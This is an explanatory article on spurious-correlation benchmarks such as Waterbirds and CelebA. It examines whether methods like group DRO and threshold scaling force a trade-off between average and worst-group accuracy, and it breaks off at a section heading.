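# Whether spurious-correlation benchmarks force a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy

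## Groups, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a cue that does not define the label. Classifiers, programs that learn to assign labels from labelled examples, can rely on such a cue instead of on what the label describes. Since about 2019, machine-learning researchers have studied this failure on a small set of benchmarks, datasets in which the misleading cue is known in advance and recorded for every example. Training methods that make a classifier more accurate where the cue misleads often make it slightly less accurate overall.

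The Waterbirds benchmark contains pictures such as one of a gull in a bamboo forest. The correct label for that picture is "waterbird", since a gull is a seabird. But 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, so a classifier that relies on the background will label the gull a landbird. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that defines the label. The background is the spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. Other papers call the core feature "stable" or "invariant" and the spurious feature a "shortcut".

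A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the majority groups the spurious feature agrees with the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the minority groups it disagrees (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water). The recorded label determines the group, so a mislabelled picture is also in the wrong group.

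### The benchmarks

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. They labelled seventeen kinds of seabird and waterfowl as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on its usual background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

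Papers disagree about what those 56 images show. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list them as landbirds on water, and list the largest group, 3,498 images, as waterbirds on water. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) has the same assignment. The 95% rule cannot settle the matter, because it holds for both classes even if their names are swapped. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, as do *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). The species list also supports this, since seventeen kinds of waterbird in a collection of 200 species fit a class of 1,113 images much better than one of 3,682. Swapping the names doesn't affect a reported worst-group accuracy, but it would mislead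 anyone who wanted to know which pictures the rare group holds and why a classifier gets them wrong.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated traits. Sagawa and colleagues use it for a task in which a model must tell blond hair from hair of any other colour, and the spurious feature is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts non-blond women as a minority group because being female goes with being blond in this dataset, yet with 71,629 images they are the largest group. Gender is also a fairly weak cue. About three in four women are not blond, so someone who knew only a person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. The background is far more informative in Waterbirds, where 85% of the training birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of those on land are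 landbirds.

MultiNLI is a text benchmark in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Three labels and two values of this feature give six groups, the smallest of which, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. Pairs with a negation word are contradictions 76% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the whole dataset. Only about 7% of pairs contain such a word, though, so Idrissi and colleagues call the correlation mild. *Just Train Twice* also points out that with three labels it is unclear which groups are the majority and which the minority, so it is simplest to track all six.

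*Mind the GAP* gives the count for every group in these three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
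| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
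| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |

The last column matters for measuring worst-group accuracy precisely. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so each image accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy.

The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose training and test distributions differ, has 16 groups, one for each pair of identity and label. These groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Idrissi and colleagues train on a coarser version that records only whether a comment mentions any identity. It has four groups, the smallest with 12,731 of 269,038 comments.

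*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, an artificial task. The label is whether a handwritten digit is below five, but it is flipped at random for a quarter of the images. Each digit is then coloured red or green so that the colour agrees with the resulting label 80% or 90% of the time in the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test set. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label only 75% of the time, less often than colour does in training.

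### Three accuracies

Write $f$ for a classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its recorded label and $g$ for its group. The accuracy on a group is the probability that the classifier returns the recorded label for an example drawn from that group:

$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f) = P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_g \pi_g \,\mathrm{acc}_g(f), \qquad \pi_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \pi_g = 1,$$

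where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ in some stated distribution. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_g \,\mathrm{acc}_g(f).$$

Some papers state the same thing in terms of error, as the maximum over groups. No weights enter the minimum, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. And since a weighted mean can never lie below the smallest of the numbers that go into it, worst-group accuracy is at most equal to average accuracy, whatever the weights. (CivilComments is an exception to this bookkeeping. Its 16 groups overlap and leave out comments that mention no identity, so the average there is a mean over comments and not over groups.)

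Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted, and in Waterbirds the choice makes a large difference. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. A classifier that answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background is right on every image in the majority groups and wrong on every image in the minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Its average accuracy is 95% with the training set's weights and 50% with the test set's.

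Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure accuracy for each group on the test set and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, defines average accuracy as accuracy over all samples and separately reports an "adjusted accuracy" that weights every group equally. Averages from different papers may not be comparable, so a claim that a method lowers average accuracy means little unless it specifies which average.

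### Training methods and the best possible classifier

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the prediction for an example gets further from the recorded label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, minimises the mean loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

It makes no use of groups, and a group with 1% of the examples has roughly 1% of the influence on the result.

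Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the mean loss of whichever group currently has the highest,

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of the group. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues each group has a weight, which goes up while the group's loss is high, and the classifier trains on the weighted loss.

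Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups contribute equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. It randomly reduces every group to the size of the smallest and trains on the remaining examples with the ordinary mean loss. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

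Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling all require a group label for each training example. Once trained, the classifier predicts from the image or text alone, without group labels.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is not a training method but an ideal to compare trained classifiers with. For each input it returns the label that is most probable given that input,

$$f^*(x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x),$$

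and no classifier has a higher average accuracy on the distribution that $P$ describes. It can still make mistakes, where an input leaves real doubt about the label. It also belongs to one distribution: if the group weights change, $P(y \mid x)$ can change, and the best answer for some inputs may change with it.

Yang and colleagues split this probability into parts. They treat an input as a core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ together with attributes $a$, such as the background, and apply Bayes' theorem. With two of their three factors merged, the result is

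$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}) \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}.$$

The first factor is the probability of the label given the core feature alone. The second adjusts that probability for the spurious feature. It equals one if the spurious feature is independent of the label given the core feature. Otherwise it shifts the probabilities, which may change which label is most probable.

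In experiments, methods that protect the worst group tend to give up some average accuracy. An appendix to *Change is Hard* states as a general fact of practice that robustness "comes at the cost of overall accuracy on the training distribution". This observation comes from classifiers trained with particular methods on limited data. It doesn't settle whether, among all possible classifiers, including the Bayes-optimal one, a classifier that is better on the worst group must be worse on average.

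## What a trade-off means and what has been observed

Researchers use "trade-off" for three different claims about average and worst-group accuracy, and evidence for one often does not settle the other two.

A forced trade-off exists when no classifier could reach both the highest possible average accuracy and the highest possible worst-group accuracy. A training trade-off exists when, among the classifiers that one training method finds from one dataset, none is best on both measures. A threshold trade-off exists within a single trained network. The network gives each input a score, a cut-off turns the score into a label, and moving the cut-off raises one accuracy while lowering the other.

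### Three frontiers

A chart can show each classifier as a point, with average accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. No point lies above the diagonal, because worst-group accuracy never exceeds average accuracy. The frontier is the upper right edge of the points, where improving one accuracy requires lowering the other.

For a threshold trade-off, the points form a single curve, with one point for each cut-off, and the frontier is the part of the curve that slopes down from upper left to lower right. For a training trade-off, the points are all the classifiers that a method produces as a researcher varies its settings, such as the number of passes over the data or the weight on small groups, and the frontier is their outer edge. For a forced trade-off, the points are all the classifiers that could exist. The trade-off is forced if the frontier of these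 points slopes downwards anywhere. It is not forced if one point is at least as far right and as high as all the others, because the frontier is then that single point.

The cloud of all classifiers contains the other two. A method's cloud can slope downwards even if the full cloud has a corner, because the method may never find the classifier at that corner.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, describe a thought experiment that helps to draw these edges. Take two classifiers, A and B, and for each input flip a biased coin that picks A with probability $p$. Each group's accuracy is then a weighted mean of A's and B's accuracies on that group, and so is the average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy comes out at least as high as the weighted mean of the two worst-group accuracies:

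$$\min_g \big[\,p\,\mathrm{acc}_g(A) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{acc}_g(B)\big] \;\ge\; p\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{wg}}(A) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{wg}}(B).$$

If a classifier may choose at random between two models for each prediction, the frontier between average and worst-group accuracy never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Trained models that fall below such a line are therefore not on the frontier.

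Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, distinguish the ideal frontier from the reachable one in a regression problem where one linear formula must serve two groups. Reaching a chosen point on the ideal frontier requires knowing the full distribution of the data. With a finite sample, one can only estimate that point, and the estimate lands inside the frontier. Estimation error can raise one group's error and reduce the other's, so the fitted formula may strike a different balance from the one its designer chose. Their ideal frontier covers only linear formulas, so it does not show what other kinds of predictors could achieve.

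### Group DRO against ordinary training

The comparison of the two accuracies on these benchmarks starts with Sagawa and colleagues, who trained the same networks with ERM and with group DRO. They used ResNet-50, an image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They ran both methods under default settings until the networks fitted the training data, then with a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty (a term in the loss that grows with the size of the network's weights), and then with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data. They report these test accuracies, in per cent:

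| Setting | Benchmark | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
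| | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On CelebA with the strong penalty, group DRO gains 48.9 points in worst-group accuracy and loses 2.3 points in average accuracy. On MultiNLI with early stopping, it gains 11.7 and loses 1.4. Later papers often call these losses in average accuracy the "price of robustness".

If ERM's worst group on CelebA is the 180 blond men in the test set, group DRO labels at least 88 more of them correctly than ERM does. But its average accuracy over all 19,962 test images is 2.3 points lower, a net loss of about 460 correct labels, so it must make roughly 550 more mistakes on the other images. These figures come from one method, network and dataset, so they don't establish that a classifier has to make those 550 mistakes to get the 88 blond men right.

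On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, by contrast, group DRO has both higher average accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. Its average accuracy is also higher on the training set, at 99.1% against 97.6%. This can happen because ERM minimises the mean loss plus the penalty, and the network with the lowest penalised loss need not make the fewest errors.

That win holds only against ERM with the same penalty. Across all the Waterbirds rows, the highest average accuracy is 97.4%, with a worst group at 76.9%, and the highest worst-group accuracy is 86.0%, with an average of 93.2%. No row has both, so a training trade-off remains, but most of the worst-group gain requires only a small loss in average accuracy. Group DRO's run with the strong penalty is 0.8 points lower on average than its default run and 7.7 points higher on the worst group.

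In the default rows, the two methods barely differ on CelebA. Both networks classify nearly every training image correctly in every group, but they do badly on the worst group of the test set because they generalise worse to small groups. A trade-off appears only when a penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting everything, and the two methods then misclassify different training examples. This is evidence of a training trade-off.

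Newer methods also lose average accuracy relative to ERM, but among these methods, higher worst-group accuracy mostly doesn't come with lower average accuracy. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a generative method against spurious correlations, lists published methods side by side. On CelebA, group DRO has 93.9% average and 88.9% worst-group accuracy. It beats both DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data (91.3% and 88.3%), and Just Train Twice (88.0% and 81.1%). On Waterbirds, DFR (93.3% and 92.9%) beats group DRO (92.0% and 89.9%). One exception is DISC, which has a slightly higher average than DFR on Waterbirds (93.8%) but lower worst-group accuracy (88.7%).

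Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, attribute the lower average to a mismatch between what a method optimises in training and the distribution it is tested on. They multiply each training example's loss by the ratio of its probability in the test distribution to its probability in the training distribution, so that the training objective equals the test objective in expectation. To estimate the ratio, they assume, among other things, that images with the same label and spurious feature look alike in both sets, and that every value of the spurious feature is equally common within each label at test time. They report leading results on both average and worst-group accuracy, with an average no lower than ERM's.

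This explains part of the loss without implying that the loss is necessary, but it applies to only one kind of average. They assume that the spurious feature carries no information about the label at test time, so a classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy. The average weighted by the training set's group proportions may still have to fall, because the background does help predict the bird in the training set.

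### Moving the threshold of a trained classifier

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, start from what they call "inherent trade-offs" in existing methods and show that much of the gain on the worst group needs no retraining. Their procedure, class-specific scaling, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way and then leave its weights alone.
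2. Run it on a validation set with known groups, and record its score for each class.
3. Multiply the score of one class by a factor $s$ and predict the class with the highest product. Repeat this for factors from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$, that is, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000, and keep the factor that gives the best value of the chosen accuracy. With more than two classes, fix the factor for one class before searching for the next.
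4. Use that factor on the test set.

In symbols, the classifier predicts

$$\arg\max_c \; s_c\,\hat{y}_c,$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $s_c$ its factor. With two classes this is the same as moving a threshold. Suppose the network gives "blond" a probability $p$ and "not blond" the rest. After scaling by $s$, it answers "blond" when $s\,p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/(1+s)$. A factor of 1 gives the usual threshold of one half, and a factor of 4 lowers it to 0.2.

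Blond people make up about 15% of CelebA's training images, and an ERM network tends to give blond men low scores for "blond". Lowering the threshold for "blond" correctly labels more blond men but also mislabels more people with other hair colours. On CelebA, scaling raises ERM's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%.

The main results table of the paper is easy to misread. In the row for scaled ERM it gives a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% and, a few columns along, an average accuracy of 95.8%. No single classifier has both. Seo and Han tune the factor separately for each column, so the two figures belong to two different thresholds. Their appendix gives the true pairs, where each row below is one classifier (it puts the tuned worst-group figure at 82.1%, slightly below the main table):

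| Benchmark | Method | Factor tuned for | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | No scaling | 95.5 | 34.5 |
| | ERM | Worst group | 92.2 | 82.1 |
| | ERM | Average | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| | Group DRO | No scaling | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| | Group DRO | Worst group | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| | Group DRO | Average | 93.9 | 64.9 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | No scaling | 97.2 | 76.3 |
| | ERM | Worst group | 97.2 | 81.6 |
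| | ERM | Average | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| | Group DRO | No scaling | 95.8 | 88.0 |
| | Group DRO | Worst group | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| | Group DRO | Average | 97.1 | 80.9 |

The CelebA rows for ERM show a clear threshold trade-off. The same network can have 95.8% average accuracy and 45.0% worst-group accuracy, or 92.2% and 82.1%. On Waterbirds, the equivalent choice raises worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.3 points. Both tuned versions are at least as good as the unscaled network on both measures, so the default threshold was a poor one.

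The CelebA rows also show why a trade-off from changing a classifier's threshold is little evidence of a forced one. Unscaled group DRO beats ERM tuned for the worst group by 1.0 point on average accuracy and 6.3 points on worst-group accuracy, so a different training method can improve both accuracies at the high-robustness end of ERM's curve. At the other end, ERM reaches an average accuracy of 95.8%, while no threshold takes group DRO above 93.9%.

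Some of what looks like a training trade-off is a threshold trade-off. Class reweighting, which weights each training example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class, raises ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 70.6% and lowers its average accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%. Seo and Han found that the reweighted classifier falls on the curve produced by varying ERM's threshold. They suggest that existing training methods may mostly adjust predictions as a threshold change does, without teaching the network to ignore the spurious feature. Their data fit this suggestion for class reweighting, but less well for group DRO, which reaches points off ERM's curve.

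They also tried a finer version, which sorts inputs into 20 clusters by the network's internal features and tunes separate factors for each cluster. They present it as a way to ease the trade-off and improve both accuracies, but in the two matched pairs below, only worst-group accuracy improves. On CelebA, with the factors tuned for the worst group, the finer version raises ERM's worst-group accuracy from 82.1% with a single factor to 87.2%, and lowers its average accuracy from 92.2% to 91.5%. On Waterbirds, it raises worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 89.3% and lowers average accuracy from 97.2% to 94.1%.

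Correcting a classifier after training is an older idea. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) froze an ERM network and either retrained its last layer or changed its decision threshold. They reported that, with such corrections, making networks larger can improve both average and worst-group performance. They took these results as evidence that ERM networks already produce reasonable internal features and scores. Their threshold depends on the value of the spurious feature, so on CelebA men and women can have different cut-offs. Seo and Han tried a similar correction, using a small extra classifier to guess the spurious feature at test time, and raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.5%, level with unscaled group DRO.

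### Robust coverage

Since any trained network can move along a curve, comparing two methods at their default thresholds partly compares two arbitrary cut-offs. Seo and Han therefore summarise the whole curve in one number, which they call robust coverage. For each of 1,000 evenly spaced levels of average accuracy between 0 and 1, they look for the scaling factor that keeps the average at or above that level and gives the highest worst-group accuracy. Robust coverage is the mean of these 1,000 values:

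$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=0}^{D-1} \max_s \Big\{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{wg}}(s) \;:\; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{avg}}(s) \ge \tfrac{d}{D}\Big\}, \qquad D = 1000.$$

In effect, it measures the area under the frontier that one network traces as its thresholds change. ERM scores 83.0 on CelebA, well ahead of Just Train Twice at 77.3 and Learning from Failure at 74.1. (Learning from Failure trains a second network on the examples that are hard for a deliberately biased first network.) At default thresholds, both methods had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, with 75.1% for Just Train Twice and 55.6% for Learning from Failure against 34.5% for ERM. Group DRO still leads on the area measure, with 87.3.

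A weakness of robust coverage as a measure of the trade-off is that it assigns the same value, the peak worst-group accuracy, to every level of average accuracy below the one where that peak occurs. For ERM on CelebA, the peak occurs at an average accuracy of roughly 92%, so about nine-tenths of the sum repeats one number. The range from 92% to 96%, where ERM's worst-group accuracy rises as its average accuracy falls, contributes very little. Two networks with the same peak worst-group accuracy would therefore score almost alike, even if one lost much more average accuracy to reach it.

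### Worst-group accuracy against precision

*Change is Hard* also reports a "fundamental tradeoff", but it is between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, not average accuracy. A class's precision is the share of the inputs a model assigns to it that really belong to it, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. In scatter plots of trained models, worst-group accuracy falls as worst-case precision rises. Adjusted accuracy, which weights all groups equally, rises with worst-group accuracy.

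The precision result follows from how rare some classes are. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. Suppose a network correctly labels 70% of the blond people at one threshold and mislabels 3% of the others. It labels 1,862 blond people and 519 others as blond, for a precision of 78%. At a lower threshold, it correctly labels 90% of the blond people and mislabels 10% of the others. That is 2,394 blond people and 1,730 others labeled as blond, and precision drops to 58%. Average accuracy falls from 93.4% to 90.0%, while worst-group accuracy rises from 70% to 90% if the error rates are the same for men and women.

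A perfect classifier would score 100% on worst-group accuracy, worst-case precision and every kind of average, so these metrics don't force a trade-off. The plots show how imperfect classifiers distribute their errors, so they illustrate training and threshold trade-offs. Whether a perfect classifier can exist depends on whether the core feature fully predicts the label.

The positive relation between worst-group and adjusted accuracy follows almost directly from how adjusted accuracy is defined. In CelebA, each of the four groups counts for a quarter of adjusted accuracy, so a gain of 48.9 points for blond men adds about 12 points. The same gain adds less than half a point to ordinary average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the test set. A method can therefore raise adjusted accuracy a great deal while its ordinary average falls.

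### How the choice of models can hide an inverse relation

Scatter plots of many models can hide a trade-off as well as suggest one. Earlier large studies had almost never found an inverse relation between accuracy on data like the training data (in-distribution) and accuracy on shifted data (out-of-distribution). In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) suspected that the selection of models explained this.

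Their main test used Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumour tissue in slide images, where the shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer with ERM for one to ten passes over the data, using ten more seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained a more varied set of 24,000 models, 24 at a time, by adding a loss term that penalises two classifiers for responding to the same directions in the features.

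Among models built from a single pretrained network, those trained longer had higher in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This inverse relation was obvious across the varied models, but it disappeared when the researchers plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all ten pretrained networks on the same chart. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and widely scattered out-of-distribution accuracy. An earlier study had reported this pattern as the absence of a trade-off.

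On Waterbirds, they trained classifiers with ERM, with resampling to balance the groups, and with a method that mixes pairs of images, and recorded accuracy after every training epoch. In-distribution accuracy was again inversely related to worst-group accuracy, both for a fully trained ResNet-50 and for a linear classifier on frozen features. They also found an inverse relation on four of five datasets other than Camelyon17.

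Researchers who keep only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy discard those that do well on the worst group with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy, so they can't discover the trade-off. Teney and colleagues conclude that high out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes "requires" giving up in-distribution accuracy. But they also point out that the best published methods on Camelyon17, which build in additional knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest in-distribution and the highest out-of-distribution accuracy in the paper's experiments. The trade-off they found therefore comes from how the models were trained and isn't forced by the benchmark.

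Liang and colleagues compared a wider range of models. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 models with ERM, varying the architecture, training length and other settings. One subpopulation typically made up 90% of the training data and the other 10%. When they plotted majority accuracy against minority accuracy, the points formed a crescent, which they call a "moon shape". On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, the curve was strongly bent, and over part of it models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. On the datasets without a spurious correlation, models that did better on the majority tended to do better on the minority too.

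An experiment to check the cause used photographs of birds, cars, horses and planes, where the label was air or land and the spurious feature was vehicle or animal. The training set always had 10,000 images, with 5,000 per class and 6,000 vehicles, and only the strength of the correlation between label and feature changed. The curve bent more when the correlation was stronger.

With the 90/10 mixture, a researcher who looks only at average accuracy can move along the curve without noticing. A one-point gain on the majority adds 0.9 points to the average, so the minority can lose up to nine points before the average falls. Group DRO and two other robust methods produced the same crescent on the MetaShift dataset of cats and dogs. The crescent describes what training tends to produce, but by the coin-flip argument it can't be the frontier of all classifiers, because the models deviated substantially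 from the straight line between two of them.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, report the largest loss among these findings, in a setting without a fixed set of classes. They collected 124 questions about images that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue, such as calling the weather rainy because someone holds an umbrella in the sun. For each question they generated ten synthetic images that contain the same cue. They then fine-tuned two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, on about 70% of the 124 cues and tested them on cues that they had held out. They also tested the models on ordinary questions from the same source benchmarks. Accuracies are in per cent:

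| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, held-out misleading cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, held-out misleading cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |

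Fine-tuning on the synthetic images more than doubles Qwen's accuracy on misleading cues but lowers its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovers about half of that loss but reduces the gain on misleading cues. For both models, raising the share of misleading examples from 0% to 100% increases accuracy on misleading cues and decreases accuracy on ordinary questions, so the choice of training mix involves a trade-off between the two.

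The researchers take the loss as a sign that the models rely on shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. A simpler possibility is that training only on questions where the obvious cue points to the wrong answer rewards a model for avoiding the obvious answer, which hurts it on ordinary questions. The loss isn't universal. In the row for the original misleading questions, Qwen gains ten points and loses nothing, while Llama gains more and loses seven. The held-out test has only about 25 original questions in each split, so one question is worth about four points.

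Every question in both sets has a correct answer that the image supports. A model that read each image correctly would do well on both, so even a 14-point loss is not evidence of a forced trade-off.

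## The argument from a core feature that fully predicts the label

The reasoning about the fine-tuned models, that a correct reading of every image leaves nothing to trade, gives a general argument against a forced trade-off. It has three premises:

1. The recorded label is an exact function of the core feature, in the training data and the test data alike.
2. Every input shows its core feature.
3. The model class, meaning the set of classifiers that a training method chooses from, contains the classifier that applies this function.

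If all three hold, that classifier predicts the recorded label for every example, so no classifier can have a higher worst-group accuracy, or a higher average accuracy under any weighting of the groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $c(x)$ for the core feature of input $x$ and $h$ for the function that turns it into a label. Premise 1 states that $y = h(c(x))$, premise 2 ensures that $c(x)$ exists for every input, and premise 3 puts $f_{\text{core}} = h \circ c$ in the model class. Then $f_{\text{core}}(x) = y$ for every example, so

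$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f_{\text{core}}) = 1 \ \text{ for every } g, \qquad \sum_g \pi_g \cdot 1 = 1, \qquad \min_g 1 = 1.$$

No accuracy can exceed 1, so the frontier is a single point. The result doesn't depend on the weights $\pi_g$, so it holds for whichever average a paper reports. The proof doesn't use the spurious feature, so that feature's correlation with the label can be arbitrarily strong. The groups can also overlap, as they do in CivilComments.

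Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. They call such a feature a "perfect stable feature" and conclude that the best predictor on the training distribution is also the best on every distribution in which only the link between label and spurious feature has changed. They don't discuss worst-group accuracy at this point, but their conclusion extends to it, because a predictor that is always right has perfect accuracy in every group.

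The premise appeared earlier in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which lists "fully predictive invariant features" as the first of five conditions for an easy task and also gives Waterbirds and CelebA as examples. The paper's formal version combines all three premises into one requirement, that some classifier in the model class has zero error on every distribution under consideration.

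The argument also holds approximately when $f_{\text{core}}$ makes a few errors. Suppose it is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group. Its average and worst-group accuracy are then both at least $1-\varepsilon$, so no other classifier can beat it by more than $\varepsilon$ on either measure, and any forced trade-off is at most that large. But the bound must hold in every group, so three wrong labels in a group of 56 images already push $\varepsilon$ above 5%.

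### Mislabelled images

Waterbirds comes close to satisfying premise 1 by construction. Each bird's label comes from looking up its species, as recorded in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, in a list of waterbirds that *Just Train Twice* reproduces. The label is therefore an exact function of the recorded species, though the species record or the list could contain errors.

An error in the species labels breaks the premise that the core feature fully predicts the label. Suppose 100 pictures of gulls on land differ in nothing relevant to the label, but 99 are labeled "waterbird" and one is mislabeled "landbird". A classifier that answers "waterbird" for all of them gets one wrong, and no rule gets all 100 right. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of datasets with many similar classes, puts the error rate of the collection's species labels at about 4%. The rate in Waterbirds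 should be lower, because a gull recorded as the wrong species of gull is still labeled a waterbird.

An error in the list harms the argument much less. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds carry the waterbird label because species names are similar. For example, a species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Eastern Towhee, a large sparrow, as a waterbird. The error probably comes from a text search for "tern", which is on the list of waterbirds and also matches the end of "Eastern". The same search would also match the Western Meadowlark.

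Labeling towhees as waterbirds is biologically wrong, but the label is still an exact function of the species. A classifier that calls every towhee a waterbird matches the label of every towhee in the dataset, so premise 1 holds. The premise would fail if someone trained on the original labels and tested on corrected ones, so it has to cover both training and test data.

### Hidden birds

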